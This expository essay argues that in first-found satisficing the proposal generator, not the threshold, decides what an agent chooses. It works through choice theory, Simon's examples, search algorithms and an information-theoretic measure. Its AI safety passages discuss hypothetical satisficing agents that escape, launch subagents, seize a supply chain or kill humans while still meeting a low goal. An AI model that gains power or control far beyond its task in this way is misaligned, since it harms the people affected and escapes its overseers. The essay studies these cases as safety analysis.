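# The proposal generator as the real optimizer in first-found satisficing

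## What is first-found satisficing, and what does the order of proposals decide?

A satisficing agent searches only until it finds an option that is good enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) explains that the word combines "satisfying" and "sufficing". A satisficer is usually contrasted with a maximizer, which takes the option with the highest value among all those available. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the satisficer as aiming at a range of acceptable outcomes rather than the maximizer's single best option.

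More than one option is usually acceptable, so something has to settle which one the agent ends up with. In first-found satisficing, the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first whose value reaches a fixed threshold. The process that supplies the options, such as a person's memory, a search program or a queue of buyers, is the proposal generator, and it fixes the order in which the agent examines them. Economists have known since Simon that this order matters. Writers on AI safety reached the same conclusion while asking whether a machine built to stop at "good enough" would do less damage than one built to maximize.

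### The three parts of the rule

Let X be the set of options. A value function u gives each option x a number u(x). The threshold t, which Simon called the "aspiration level", is the lowest value at which the agent accepts an option. The agent tests options one at a time, in the order of a proposal sequence x1, x2, x3, .... It computes u(x1), and if u(x1) ≥ t, it takes x1 and stops. Otherwise it goes on to x2, and so on. It therefore takes xn, where n is the smallest index for which u(xn) ≥ t.

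The value function u and the threshold t determine the acceptable set, A = {x in X : u(x) ≥ t}, and nothing else about the choice. The agent can end up with any member a of A, depending on the order of proposals. If a comes before every other member, all the proposals ahead of it fail the test, a passes, and the agent takes it. No order leads the agent to take an unacceptable option, provided that an acceptable one is proposed.

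Moving unacceptable options around in the sequence changes how long the search lasts but not which option the agent chooses. Changing the values of acceptable options doesn't affect the choice either, as long as they stay at or above t. Even if an option became a thousand times more valuable, an agent that met another acceptable option first would never reach it.

Here is an invented case. An agent has to get 100 chairs by Friday. The value of a plan is its probability of success, and the threshold is 0.90. There are five plans:

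- buy from local shops: 0.80
- order from one supplier: 0.92
- order from three suppliers: 0.96
- buy the supplier: 0.98
- control the supply chain: 0.999

Only the local shops fall short. The other four plans are acceptable, and the agent carries out whichever it finds first.

| Proposal order | Plans tested | Plan taken | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| local shops, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier, control the supply chain | 2 | one supplier | 0.92 |
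| three suppliers, control the supply chain, local shops, one supplier, buy the supplier | 1 | three suppliers | 0.96 |
| local shops, control the supply chain, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier | 2 | control the supply chain | 0.999 |

The agent has the same goal and the same standard in all three rows. The five plans can come in 120 orders, and each of the four acceptable plans is taken in exactly 30 of them. Ordering from one supplier is a mild option, meaning an acceptable one with little effort and few side effects. Controlling the supply chain is a power-gaining option, meaning one that reaches the goal by acquiring far more control than the goal needs. Both pass the acceptance test, because u measures only how likely the chairs are to arrive. A maximizer would take control of the supply chain whatever the order, and the satisficer does the same under the order in the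 last row, after looking at two plans.

### Simon's chess player and Simon's house seller

The rule goes back to Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed a chooser who knows his alternatives, ranks all their consequences and computes the best. Simon wanted a chooser with the knowledge and computing capacity that real organisms have. He first simplified the pay-offs by letting the chooser sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of placing them on a full scale of values. A man selling his house, for example, might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory.

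This greatly reduces the computation. Simon compared it to the difference in linear programming between finding a plan that meets a list of requirements and finding the best plan. A minimum pay-off is one more requirement on the list, and once a plan meets it, there is no need to check whether a better plan exists. He also tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations, but because he searched for a clearly good line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

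But a test that many options can pass does not give a unique answer, which Simon discussed in section 3.1 of the paper. In most formal models, the chooser evaluates every alternative before choosing. Simon observed that people often go through alternatives in sequence, in which case "we may regard the first satisfactory alternative" as the one they select. He then gave two cases with very different results.

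A chess player who finds a move that forces mate generally plays it without worrying whether others do too. If several do, Simon thought it would be very hard to predict which one the player would choose, since "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". When someone sells a house, buyers turn up one after another, so the order of the offers is set by the environment and determines which satisfactory offer comes first. Suppose offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000 arrive in that order. A seller with a $15,000 threshold takes $16,000. If the last two buyers had arrived in the opposite order, he would have got $25,000. Simon knew the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, and one of his answers was that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next.

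The seller's proposals come from other people, and anyone can watch them arrive, whereas the chess player's generator is in the player's own head. Earlier in the paper, Simon wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie within the skin of the organism, meaning limits such as how fast it can move or compute. An order of proposals that the player neither chooses nor knows about fits that description well, although Simon did not draw the connection.

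His chess example also makes the gap look more harmless than it is. One forced mate is as good as another, so it doesn't matter that the theory does not predict which one the player will find. The chair plans differ greatly in ways that the test ignores, so without a theory of the order of proposals, we cannot predict what the agent will do to the furniture trade.

Simon offered a way to narrow the choice by letting the aspiration level move. It rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so over a series of choices there tends to be a satisfactory option but not too many. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory may also widen the set of alternatives. Wall built both adjustments into a simulation of managers searching for better policies, and found that aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero, as the managers' problems became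 more interdependent. Strict first-found satisficing keeps the threshold fixed. Raising it would not help much with the chairs anyway, because at 0.99 the only acceptable plan is control of the supply chain.

The threshold can itself be optimized. In an appendix, Simon worked out that a seller who knew the probability distribution of offers on every future day should set each day's acceptance price equal to the sale price he could expect if he kept the house that day and priced it optimally from then on. Simon doubted that real sellers have this information. They start with a high price and adjust it as they see the offers. In both cases, the seller sets the threshold but doesn't control the order in which offers arrive.

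Later accounts mostly go no further than Simon did in explaining the order of options. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) restate the rule as selecting the first option in a sequence that satisfies the aspiration level. Wall breaks the rule down into sequential examination, an aspiration level and a stopping rule. None of these three parts determines which option an agent will look at first.

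### What an observer can learn from the choices

Economists who wanted to test satisficing against data had to model the search order. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, build their model from a utility function, a threshold and a search order that varies at random. In their example, a traveller in a bookshop before a flight goes through the books one by one and buys the first that is funny, well reviewed and long enough for the journey. If no book will do, the traveller goes back and buys the best of those on the shelves. Without some such provision, an agent that finds nothing acceptable would make no choice.

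They work through an example with three options, a, b and c, where a and b are acceptable and c is not. Each of the six possible orders has its own probability. The orders in which a comes before b have a total probability of 3/8, so the agent chooses a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8. It never chooses c. These probabilities do not depend on whether a is better than b. According to Aguiar and colleagues, a defining feature of the model is that differences in utility above the threshold do not affect behaviour.

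Their first general result is negative. If the probabilities of the search orders can vary without restriction from one set of options to the next, satisficing can account for any pattern of choices. If every option is acceptable, the first one found is always chosen, so each option is chosen as often as it comes first in the search order. The choices then depend only on the generator, not on the utility function or the threshold.

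To get predictions from the model, they assume that each option in every set has some chance of being examined first. An observer who sees choices from enough different sets can then identify the acceptable options, because the agent picks each of them at least some of the time from every set that contains it. The agent's choices can vary at random only among these options. If the assumption holds for the chair buyer, then over many Fridays each of the four acceptable plans would sometimes come first. An observer would see all four carried out and could infer a threshold between 0.80 and 0.92.

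With a fixed order the observer learns much less. If the agent always considers plans in the same order, whatever plans are on offer, and at least one is acceptable, then removing a plan it did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. Economists expect this kind of consistency from a maximizer, so an outsider could describe the agent as maximizing something. But the ranking the outsider recovered would put the acceptable plans in their order of proposal, and it need not agree with u. Aguiar and colleagues note that, for this sort of reason, ordinary choice data have long been known not to distinguish satisficing from maximizing, and other researchers have looked for richer records, such as the order in which people visited web pages before they bought. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a study of consumers, likewise collected data on both search and choice, because satisficing depends on the order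 of evaluation.

### Armstrong's complaint that satisficers are underdefined

For an economist, the missing order is a prediction problem. Stuart Armstrong, writing on the forum LessWrong in March 2015, saw it as a safety problem. He objected that nothing in the definition of a satisficer requires it to do the minimum needed to reach its goal and otherwise leave the world alone, though many people picture it that way.

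Armstrong's example is an agent whose utility grows with the number of paperclips it builds, with some peculiar extra rewards at astronomically large numbers. As a satisficer, it seeks an expected utility of at least 0.5, which it can reach by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. The agent might press the button and do nothing more. It might also turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility, since a maximizer would press the button too, or rewrite itself as a machine dedicated to pressing buttons. It might write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and get Reddit users to think up creative ways of pressing the button. Or it might break out, send off a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these satisfy the agent's goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, concluded that designers who want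 a low-impact agent have to define low impact and code it, and should not expect satisficing to provide it.

A comment under that post, apparently by the forum user Vaniver, supplies the missing part. A later comment credits Vaniver with the complaint that Armstrong had named no threshold. According to the first comment, a well-specified satisficer has a function u(x) for the desirability of a solution, a threshold, and a proposal sequence that determines which solution it considers at each step. Given these and the set of possible solutions, one can "know exactly which solution x will be picked".

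The reply then relaxes each part. The threshold could depend on what the search has found so far. The next proposal could depend on the values of earlier ones, so that the generator learns as it goes. The sequence could be partly random, in which case the specification yields a probability distribution over solutions instead of a single known one. The reply also suggests ordering proposals from little effort and few side effects to a great deal of both.

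The first-found rule answers the objection that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, because the order of proposals now determines what the agent does. Armstrong's agent presses the button and stops if that plan comes first, and turns the universe into cream cheese if that plan comes first instead. Armstrong's worry still stands, though, because the value function and the threshold give no protection against the worse plans. Any protection has to come from the order of proposals or from an addition to the rule. Another comment in the same thread describes an agent that is content with ten paperclips. If the difference between making them and making them while killing all humans is small, the agent may go with whichever plan its search finds first. The commenter adds that many proposed satisficers are optimization algorithms with an unusual stopping condition, such as one that climbs towards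 the maximum and halts at 90 per cent of it, and that they may keep some of the drawbacks of optimizers.

Part of the disagreement in the thread is over the meaning of "satisficer". Armstrong added a note saying that he used the word informally for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the universe, with a threshold that shifts according to how easy the goal is. The reply used the traditional sense, and the literature does little to settle the question. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009) complained that satisficing still had no standard formalization half a century after Simon, and Giarlotta and Petralia observed that its meaning depends so much on context that its testable implications may be unclear.

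### Why capping the utility gives a different rule

First-found satisficing is easy to confuse with maximizing a capped utility. An agent with capped utility ignores benefits above some level c and maximizes the expected value E[min(U, c)], where U is the utility of the outcome. A question posted on the same forum, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, distinguishes the two. Its satisficer searches for an action whose expected utility exceeds a threshold and takes the first one it finds. The agent with capped utility is still a maximizer, but of a different function, and the questioner expects it to have the usual problems of maximizers.

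Capping the utility does not change the agent's choice in the chair example. Let U be 1 if the 100 chairs arrive by Friday and 0 if they do not, so that the expected value of U is the probability of success. If U is capped at 0.90, a success counts for 0.90 and a failure for 0, so each plan's expected capped utility is 0.90 times its probability of success. The five plans score 0.72, 0.828, 0.864, 0.882 and 0.8991. Their ranking is unchanged, so the agent, which compares all five, still takes control of the supply chain, whatever order the plans are proposed in. A cap can remove the reward for a 101st chair, but drastic plans are favoured because the agent is rewarded for making delivery of the first 100 slightly more certain, and the cap leaves that reward in place.

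One can trivially write any satisficer as a maximizer by defining a utility that equals 1 in worlds where the agent acts exactly as the satisficer would and 0 in all others. The questioner rightly sets this aside as uninteresting, since the same trick would work for a coin-tosser or a thermostat.

Moving the cap outside the expectation changes more. The quantity is then min(E[U], c), the expected utility with everything above c ignored, and the questioner takes this to be what a satisficer reasons about. With c at 0.90, the local shops score 0.80 and each of the other four plans scores exactly 0.90. An agent that maximizes this quantity faces a four-way tie that the formula doesn't break. One replier asks what a satisficer would do if every option were well above the threshold. The replier wonders whether it should take the one with the least expected utility, doubts that this would lead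 to anything reasonable, and calls the problem underspecified. For the chairs, that rule would select the single supplier, but only because the invented numbers make the mildest acceptable plan also the least reliable. First-found satisficing breaks the tie by taking whichever of the four plans the generator proposes first.

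## When does a first-found satisficer choose what a maximizer would choose?

Under one of the orders in the chair example, the satisficer took control of the supply chain, as a maximizer would have. Two easily confused claims connect satisficing with maximizing.

- The fixed-order claim: an agent that always goes through its options in the same order chooses as if it were maximizing some function.
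- The best-first claim: an agent that meets its options in descending order of u chooses the option that maximizes u itself.

The function in the fixed-order claim may be largely unrelated to u, and can even rank the acceptable options in the reverse of u's order. Only the best-first claim gives a reason to expect a satisficer to choose what a maximizer of u would choose.

### A fixed order makes the choices consistent

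One choice cannot show that an agent is maximizing anything, because any option is the best according to some ranking. We need to know what the agent would choose from many menus (sets of available options). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call the full record of these choices a choice function. The choice function is "rationalizable" if the agent always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu according to a single ranking. They put no limits on what the ranking can be, so a person who always chose the most painful option would count as rational.

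The usual test is condition α, which requires that an agent that chooses x from a menu still choose x when other options are removed. A maximizer passes, since removing other options leaves the best one still the best. When the number of options is finite, any agent that passes is choosing by some ranking. We can find the ranking by removing the option the agent chooses from the full set, then the one it chooses from the rest, and so on until no options are left. The order of removal is the ranking. To see why, take any menu M and let m be the member of M that was removed first. When the agent chose m, all the other members of M were still available, so by condition α the agent also chooses m from M.

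Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, shows that a satisficer with a fixed order passes the test. Suppose it chooses *a* from menu B, and A is a smaller menu that contains *a*. The options in A come in the same order as in B, with some removed. If *a* is acceptable, every option ahead of it in B was unacceptable. Removing options puts nothing new ahead of *a*, so *a* is also the first acceptable option in A.

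If a is unacceptable, so is everything else in B, and the agent must have used a fallback rule. Rubinstein's satisficer takes the last option on the list, which is also the last in any part of B that contains it. The satisficer in Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Search and Satisficing*, goes back and takes the best option, which is also the best in any part of B that contains it. (If two options tie for best, the agent can take whichever came first.) Condition α therefore holds under both rules. It also holds for an agent that would rather do nothing than take an unacceptable option, if we add "do nothing" to every menu and rank it just below the acceptable options.

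We can also write down a function that the agent maximizes. Let there be N options, and let r(x) be the place of option x in the fixed order, from 1 to N. Define

- w(x) = 2N + 1 − r(x) if x is acceptable,
- w(x) = r(x) if x is unacceptable.

Acceptable options score at least N + 1 and unacceptable ones at most N. If a menu contains acceptable options, the earliest of them scores highest, and the agent takes it. If it contains none, the last option scores highest, and the agent falls back on that. For an agent that falls back on the best option instead, we score the unacceptable options in order of u, starting at 1 for the worst.

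Osborne and Rubinstein give an example of how much this ranking can differ from the agent's values. Options a, b, c and d have values −1, −2, 1 and 3, the threshold is 0, and the agent considers them alphabetically. The ranking that explains its choices is c, d, b, a. Option d is worth three times as much as c but ranks below it, and b is worse than a but ranks above it.

The five chair plans form 31 non-empty menus. For each of four fixed orders, the table lists the ranking that order produces at a threshold of 0.90 and the number of menus on which the satisficer takes the plan with the highest u.

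| Fixed order | Ranking that explains the choices | Menus where the choice maximizes u |
|---|---|---|
| local shops, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier, control the supply chain | one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier, control the supply chain, local shops | 9 of 31 |
| three suppliers, control the supply chain, local shops, one supplier, buy the supplier | three suppliers, control the supply chain, one supplier, buy the supplier, local shops | 17 of 31 |
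| local shops, control the supply chain, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier | control the supply chain, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier, local shops | 23 of 31 |
| control the supply chain, buy the supplier, three suppliers, one supplier, local shops | control the supply chain, buy the supplier, three suppliers, one supplier, local shops | 31 of 31 |

All four agents are consistent, and each maximizes its own w. The agent in the first row chooses what a maximizer of u would choose only on the nine menus with at most one acceptable plan, where it cannot choose differently. It takes control of the supply chain only if the menu offers no other acceptable plan.

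### Only a descending order maximizes the original value

To prove the best-first claim, suppose the options on a menu arrive in descending order of u and at least one reaches the threshold t. The first option is worth at least as much as that one, so it also reaches t. The agent therefore takes the first option, and no option on the menu has a higher value.

This argument does not depend on the size of t. In the last row of the table, the agent takes control of the supply chain at a threshold of 0.90, and it would do the same at 0.50 or 0.10, so lowering the threshold does not make its choice any milder. If the threshold is above 0.999, no plan passes and the fallback rule decides. An agent that goes back for the best plan still takes control of the supply chain, while one that takes the last plan on the list goes to the local shops.

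An agent whose threshold is low enough to accept everything takes whatever comes first. So for an agent to choose the best option from a single menu at every threshold, the best option has to come first, but the others can follow in any order. For it to choose the best option from every menu, including every menu of two, the whole list has to be in descending order, apart from ties.

The requirement is weaker when the threshold is given, because the best option then only has to come before the other acceptable ones. In the third row, the agent considers the local shops first, but they fail at a threshold of 0.90 and it goes on to take control of the supply chain. At 0.75 the local shops would pass, and the agent would stop there.

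If the generator is slightly wrong about the best option, but its first proposal passes the test, the satisficer still does almost as well as a maximizer. For example, if "buy the supplier" came first, the satisficer would accept 0.98 where a maximizer would get 0.999, and the effect on the supplier would be nearly the same.

### What happens if the order changes with the menu

The fixed-order claim fails when the agent uses different orders for different menus. Rubinstein's example is an employer who looks for the first graduate with an average above 85. The employer goes through the candidates alphabetically if there are fewer than five, and by social security number if there are more than five. A candidate may be the first with an average above 85 on a long list but come after another such candidate on a short one.

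The same thing can happen with the chairs. Suppose the agent considers control of the supply chain first when all five plans are available, but considers the mildest plan first when there are only two. It then chooses control of the supply chain from the full menu, but chooses the single supplier when those two plans are the only options. No ranking puts each of these plans above the other.

Osborne and Rubinstein describe how someone might exploit such an agent. The agent starts with the plan to control the supply chain, and the exploiter offers to swap it for the single supplier for a small fee. Choosing between these two, the agent accepts. The exploiter then offers to swap that for anything on the full menu, again for a fee, and the agent goes back to controlling the supply chain. It has paid two fees to end up where it started, and the swaps can begin again. Osborne and Rubinstein leave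 readers to judge how persuasive this "money pump" is. It seems weak against a satisficer, which regards both plans as good enough and so has no evident reason to pay for either swap. The argument assumes that choosing one option over another shows a preference worth money, but a satisficer's choice may show only that the option came first.

If the search order can change freely from menu to menu, satisficing is compatible with any choices, even cyclic ones such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Dean derives this in a set of slides by letting every option pass the test, as Aguiar and colleagues did for random orders.

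A fixed order is not sufficient either, if the agent compares options with each other instead of testing them one by one. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, studies an agent that has a single, hidden list and can remember only one option at a time. It compares the first two options, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and continues to the end of the list. If the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the agent chooses the best option whatever the order of the list. If they run in a circle, which Yildiz also allows, the choice can depend on the order. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. With the list a, b, c, the agent keeps a over b and then drops it for c. It ends with a if the list is b, c, a, and with b if the list is c, a, b.

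The agent chooses the last option on each list, and its choices violate condition α. In the first case it chooses c from all three options, but b when only b and c are available. A satisficer with a fixed order avoids this because it tests each option independently of the others.

Yildiz also shows that certain patterns of choice reveal that one option must come after another in the hidden list. The choices fit some list exactly when these revealed relations contain no cycle. Choices that satisfy condition α reveal no such relations, so they are compatible with every list. An observer using this method therefore can't infer anything about the order from a satisficer that always searches in the same order.

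### When the order is in plain view

So far the observer has seen only menus and choices. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) instead have the agent choose from an ordered list. The same five plans in a different order are then a different problem, and the observer can see the choice change with the order.

Rubinstein and Salant's main condition is partition independence. An agent meets it if splitting a list at any point, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order always gives the same option as choosing from the whole list. They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when it maximizes a ranking that may contain ties and, within each group of tied options, either always takes the first or always takes the last.

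A satisficer that takes the last option when nothing passes fits this description with only two groups. All acceptable options tie at the top, where the agent takes the first, and all unacceptable options tie at the bottom, where it takes the last. For example, if the list "local shops, control the supply chain, one supplier, three suppliers, buy the supplier" is cut after the second plan, the agent chooses "control the supply chain" from the first part and "one supplier" from the second. Both are acceptable, so it then takes the earlier one, "control the supply chain", which it would also choose from the uncut list.

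In this model, then, order can only break ties, so how much it matters depends on how many options are tied. If a maximizer's options all have different values, reordering its list changes nothing. The chair buyer has a four-way tie at the top, which includes both the mildest acceptable plan and the most drastic.

The model also shows that the ranking w from the fixed-order claim combines a division of plans into acceptable and unacceptable with a rule for breaking ties. An observer who sees the lists vary can separate the two.

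### When looking at options has a price

There is another sense in which a satisficer can do as well as a maximizer. Suppose the agent has to pay a cost k each time it looks at an option, and wants the highest value after subtracting these costs. Dean's slides work out the best policy for an agent that knows the probability density f of the values but not the value of any option it has yet to see. The agent may go back to an earlier option at any time. If the best value so far is v, one more look can be expected to gain

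∫ (u − v) f(u) du, taken over all values u above v.

This gain shrinks as v grows. The agent should keep looking while the gain exceeds k and stop once v reaches the threshold where the two are equal. Dean works backwards from the last option and finds that this threshold is the same at every stage and doesn't depend on the number of options. A larger k lowers the threshold, and more widely spread values raise it. Simon's house seller needed a new acceptance price for each day, whereas this agent can keep the same threshold throughout.

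For instance, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected gain from one more look is then (1 − v)²/2, and if each look reduces net value by 0.005, the threshold is exactly 0.90. The chair buyer should therefore keep looking after seeing the local shops at 0.80, where the expected gain is 0.02, and stop after seeing the single supplier at 0.92, where it is 0.0032.

Here a maximizer adopts the satisficing rule because it does not know how good the next option will be. The calculation assumes that an option's position in the list carries no information about its value. If the agent knew that the list was ordered from best to worst, it would take the first option and would not need a threshold.

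### The same point in search algorithms

For example, many programs that search for routes through a network stop at the first complete route they test, and they differ mainly in the order in which they try routes. Suppose a network has two routes from a start S to a goal G, one through A and one through B. The step from S to A has length 1 and the step from A to G has length 9, so the route through A has length 10. The step from S to B has length 4 and the step from B to G has length 2, so the route through B has length 6.

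Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before it tries another. If it takes branches alphabetically, it goes from S to A to the goal, G, and stops with a route whose total weight is 10. It would have found the lower-weight route if B had come before A in the alphabet.

Uniform-cost search keeps a queue of routes. At each step it removes the lowest-cost route, tests whether it ends at G, and if not, adds every way of extending it by one step. It starts with S–A at cost 1 and S–B at cost 4. It removes S–A, which does not end at G, and adds S–A–G at cost 10. S–B now has the lowest cost, so the search removes it and adds S–B–G at cost 6. It then removes S–B–G, finds that it ends at G, and stops. S–A–G had been in the queue since the first step, but the search never tested it because there was always a lower-cost route to remove first.

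A* search (pronounced "A star") also adds an estimate of the remaining cost to each route's cost so far. Suppose the estimate is 6 from A and 2 from B. The route S–A scores 7 and S–B scores 6, so A* extends S–B first, reaches S–B–G with a score of 6, and accepts it without extending S–A. These estimates are admissible, meaning that they never exceed the true remaining cost. An estimate of 9 from B would not be admissible. It would raise the score of S–B to 13, so A* would extend S–A first and then accept the route that costs 10.

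| Search | Route accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, A before B | S–A–G | 10 |
| Uniform-cost | S–B–G | 6 |
| A* with admissible estimates | S–B–G | 6 |
| A* with too high an estimate from B | S–A–G | 10 |

All four rows use the same acceptance test, which checks whether the route ends at G and ignores its cost. Uniform-cost search still guarantees the lowest-cost route if no step has a negative cost. Extending a route then never lowers its cost, so complete routes reach the test in ascending order of cost. This is the best-first claim with u equal to minus the cost. A* gives the same guarantee if its estimates are admissible and it can reconsider a place after finding a lower-cost way there. When it accepts a route of cost C, every unfinished route has a score of at least C. The score never overstates the cost of the finished route, so no unfinished route can end up with a cost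 below C.

### A solver that finds the best plan first

Programs for solving logical formulas show the effect even more clearly, because researchers turned a program that finds any solution into one that finds the best by changing its search order. *Planning as Satisfiability with Preferences* (Giunchiglia and Maratea, 2007) starts from a method that translates a planning problem into a formula of true-or-false variables, where each assignment of values that makes the formula true corresponds to a plan. A standard solver picks a variable, tries one value, works out the consequences, and moves to the next variable. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries the other value. It stops at the first assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

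Giunchiglia and Maratea's modified solver must settle the user's preferences first, in order of importance, and it tries to satisfy each one before it considers violating it. The test for a finished plan does not change. They report that the first plan found is then provably optimal, if any plan exists.

Their example is getting from home to work by car, bus or bike. A plan can use any one or more of the three, so there are seven plans. Suppose the most important preference is to use none of them, and the next is to avoid the bus and the bike. The solver first tries to satisfy the top preference and finds that this contradicts getting to work. It then drops that preference, keeps the other, and finds the plan of taking only the car. When the preferences have numerical weights, the program writes the total score in binary and has the solver decide the most significant digit first, so it tries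 high totals before low ones.

A solver normally chooses its next variable to reach an answer quickly, so forcing the order can slow it down exponentially. Giunchiglia and Maratea saw almost no slowdown on planning problems with at most 30 optional goals, but the solver could become much slower when preferences covered more than 45 per cent of the variables.

Di Rosa, Giunchiglia and Maratea, in *A new Approach for Solving Satisfiability Problems with Qualitative Preferences*, avoid this slowdown by leaving the order alone and changing the test. Their program lets the solver find any solution in its usual way, then requires the next solution to be better, and repeats this until no better solution exists. On a set of 21 planning problems with a limit of 30 minutes each, the solver with the forced order finished 19, in 78 seconds on average. The solver with the tightening test finished all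 21, in 2.7 seconds on average. It was at least as fast on every other class of problem except one, which both solvers finished in a fraction of a second.

Each round of this second method is a first-found search with a higher standard than the last. The final answer is optimal even if the generator has no tendency to propose good solutions early. So the test can also make a satisficing procedure a maximizer, but only if the standard keeps rising, and in first-found satisficing the standard is fixed.

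### Is one claim trivial and the other circular?

A sceptic could dismiss both claims, arguing that any behaviour can be described as maximizing some function if we can choose the function freely, and that assuming the best option comes first assumes the conclusion.

The first complaint is partly right. Condition α excludes most choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein note that with three options, only six of the 24 possible choice functions are rationalizable. With the five chair plans, there are about 310 billion choice functions, of which 120 are rationalizable, one for each ranking of the plans. Rubinstein writes that, apart from maximizing, satisficing is the only interesting general procedure he knows that satisfies the condition. So it is informative that a satisficer with a fixed order is consistent.

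But the result does not identify which ranking the agent's choices follow. We can build a satisficer that follows any of the 120 rankings by setting the threshold low enough for every plan to pass and proposing the plans in ranked order. Calling such an agent "really a maximizer" therefore doesn't help us predict anything about the supply chain until we know the order in which it proposes plans.

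The complaint about circularity has more force. The proof of the best-first claim is short because the premise already contains nearly all of the conclusion. A randomly shuffled list of five plans puts the best one first one time in five, but a generator needs information about u to put the best plan first reliably. If different plans are best under two value functions, a generator that proposes the same plan first under both is wrong under at least one. A reliable generator must therefore change its first proposal whenever the best plan changes, and picking the best plan under each value function is what a maximizer does.

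*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) offers a way to measure how much memory satisficing saves. It models the chooser as a simple machine that reads a list one option at a time, and counts the internal states the machine needs to keep track of what it has seen. A satisficer needs one state, because it only has to know that nothing has passed yet. A maximizer with n possible options needs n − 1 states, or four for the chairs, because it must remember which option is the best so far. It needs no state for the overall best option, because it can stop as soon as it sees that option.

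Salant adds that the chooser can save effort by sorting the options beforehand. If the list is already in the chooser's order of preference, as search-engine results may be, "making choices becomes trivial", and the one-state machine makes the same choices as the four-state machine. His measure covers only the work done while reading the list, and he notes that it leaves out work such as searching for the next alternative. Sorting the list still requires comparing the options, but the measure doesn't count that work because it happens before the chooser starts reading.

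The generator can consistently put the best option first only if some process has ruled out the alternatives. That process need not examine every option in full or write out a sorted list. Uniform-cost search finds the shortest route by comparing unfinished ones, and A* can rule out a whole branch based on an estimate. The comparison can also happen outside the agent and long before the choice, as when someone else has already sorted the list.

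So the best-first claim does presuppose a search for the maximum, but that search happens in the proposal generator, which the definition of satisficing does not mention. Someone who inspected only the value function, threshold and stopping rule of the agent in the last row of the chair table would see a buyer that accepts a 90 per cent chance of getting its chairs.

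## How much of the selection comes from the generator and how much from the threshold?

A buyer that always considers control of the supply chain first has done all its selecting before the test begins. Most generators merely propose some options more often than others, and the test rejects some of those proposals, so the generator and the threshold each do part of the selecting. We can measure their shares if the generator draws each proposal independently from a base distribution q, where q(x) is the probability of proposing x.

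### The test leaves the odds alone

Let q(A) be the total probability of the acceptable options. The agent takes an acceptable option x on the nth draw if n − 1 proposals in a row fail and x comes next. This has probability (1 − q(A))^(n−1) · q(x). Summing over every n gives a geometric series:

P(x) = q(x) · [1 + (1 − q(A)) + (1 − q(A))² + ...] = q(x)/q(A).

P is therefore the base distribution conditioned on passing the test. Each draw passes with probability q(A), so the agent makes 1/q(A) draws on average. If q(A) is zero, the agent searches forever.

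The test removes the options outside A and multiplies the probability of each option inside A by the same factor. The odds between any two acceptable options x and y are therefore the same as they were in the generator, so P(x)/P(y) = q(x)/q(y).

Suppose two chair buyers have the same values and the same threshold of 0.90 but different generators. The first is an ordinary buyer with base distribution q0, who thinks of the local shops half the time and of controlling the supply chain once in a hundred proposals. The second has base distribution q1, which favours plans that are likely to work, for reasons the next section explains.

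| Plan | Value | q0 proposes it | Buyer with q0 takes it | q1 proposes it | Buyer with q1 takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| local shops | 0.80 | 50% | never | 1% | never |
| one supplier | 0.92 | 30% | 60% | 4% | 4.0% |
| three suppliers | 0.96 | 15% | 30% | 10% | 10.1% |
| buy the supplier | 0.98 | 4% | 8% | 25% | 25.3% |
| control the supply chain | 0.999 | 1% | 2% | 60% | 60.6% |

With q0, the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of the single supplier over control of the supply chain, before and after the test. With q1, they are 15 to 1 in favour of control of the supply chain. The buyer makes two draws on average with q0 and 1.01 with q1.

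Because the draws are independent, a buyer may think of the local shops again after rejecting them. A more sensible generator would skip plans it has already proposed. With q0, skipping them shortens the average search from 2 draws to 1.5, but it doesn't affect the choice, since rejected plans change only the length of the search.

### Counting the selection in bits

Picking out a set with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits of selection, which is one bit for a half and two for a quarter. The ordinary buyer's test passes half of the proposals, so it supplies one bit.

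To measure what a generator contributes, we need something to compare it with. Take q0 as the ordinary generator, and let P1 be the choices of the buyer with q1. For each plan x that this buyer might take,

log2(P1(x)/q0(x)) = log2(1/q1(A)) + log2(q1(x)/q0(x)).

The left-hand side measures how much more often the buyer takes x than the ordinary generator would propose it. On the right, the first term comes from the test and the second from the difference between the two generators. If we average both sides over the choices the buyer actually makes, the left-hand side becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P1 from q0, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

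The test term is log2(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bit. The generator term is an average over the four acceptable plans, weighted by how often the buyer takes each one. Their values are log2(0.04/0.30) = −2.91, log2(0.10/0.15) = −0.58, log2(0.25/0.04) = 2.64 and log2(0.60/0.01) = 5.91, which average 4.07 bits. The buyer's choices therefore lie about 4.09 bits from ordinary proposals, and the generator accounts for more than 99 per cent of that.

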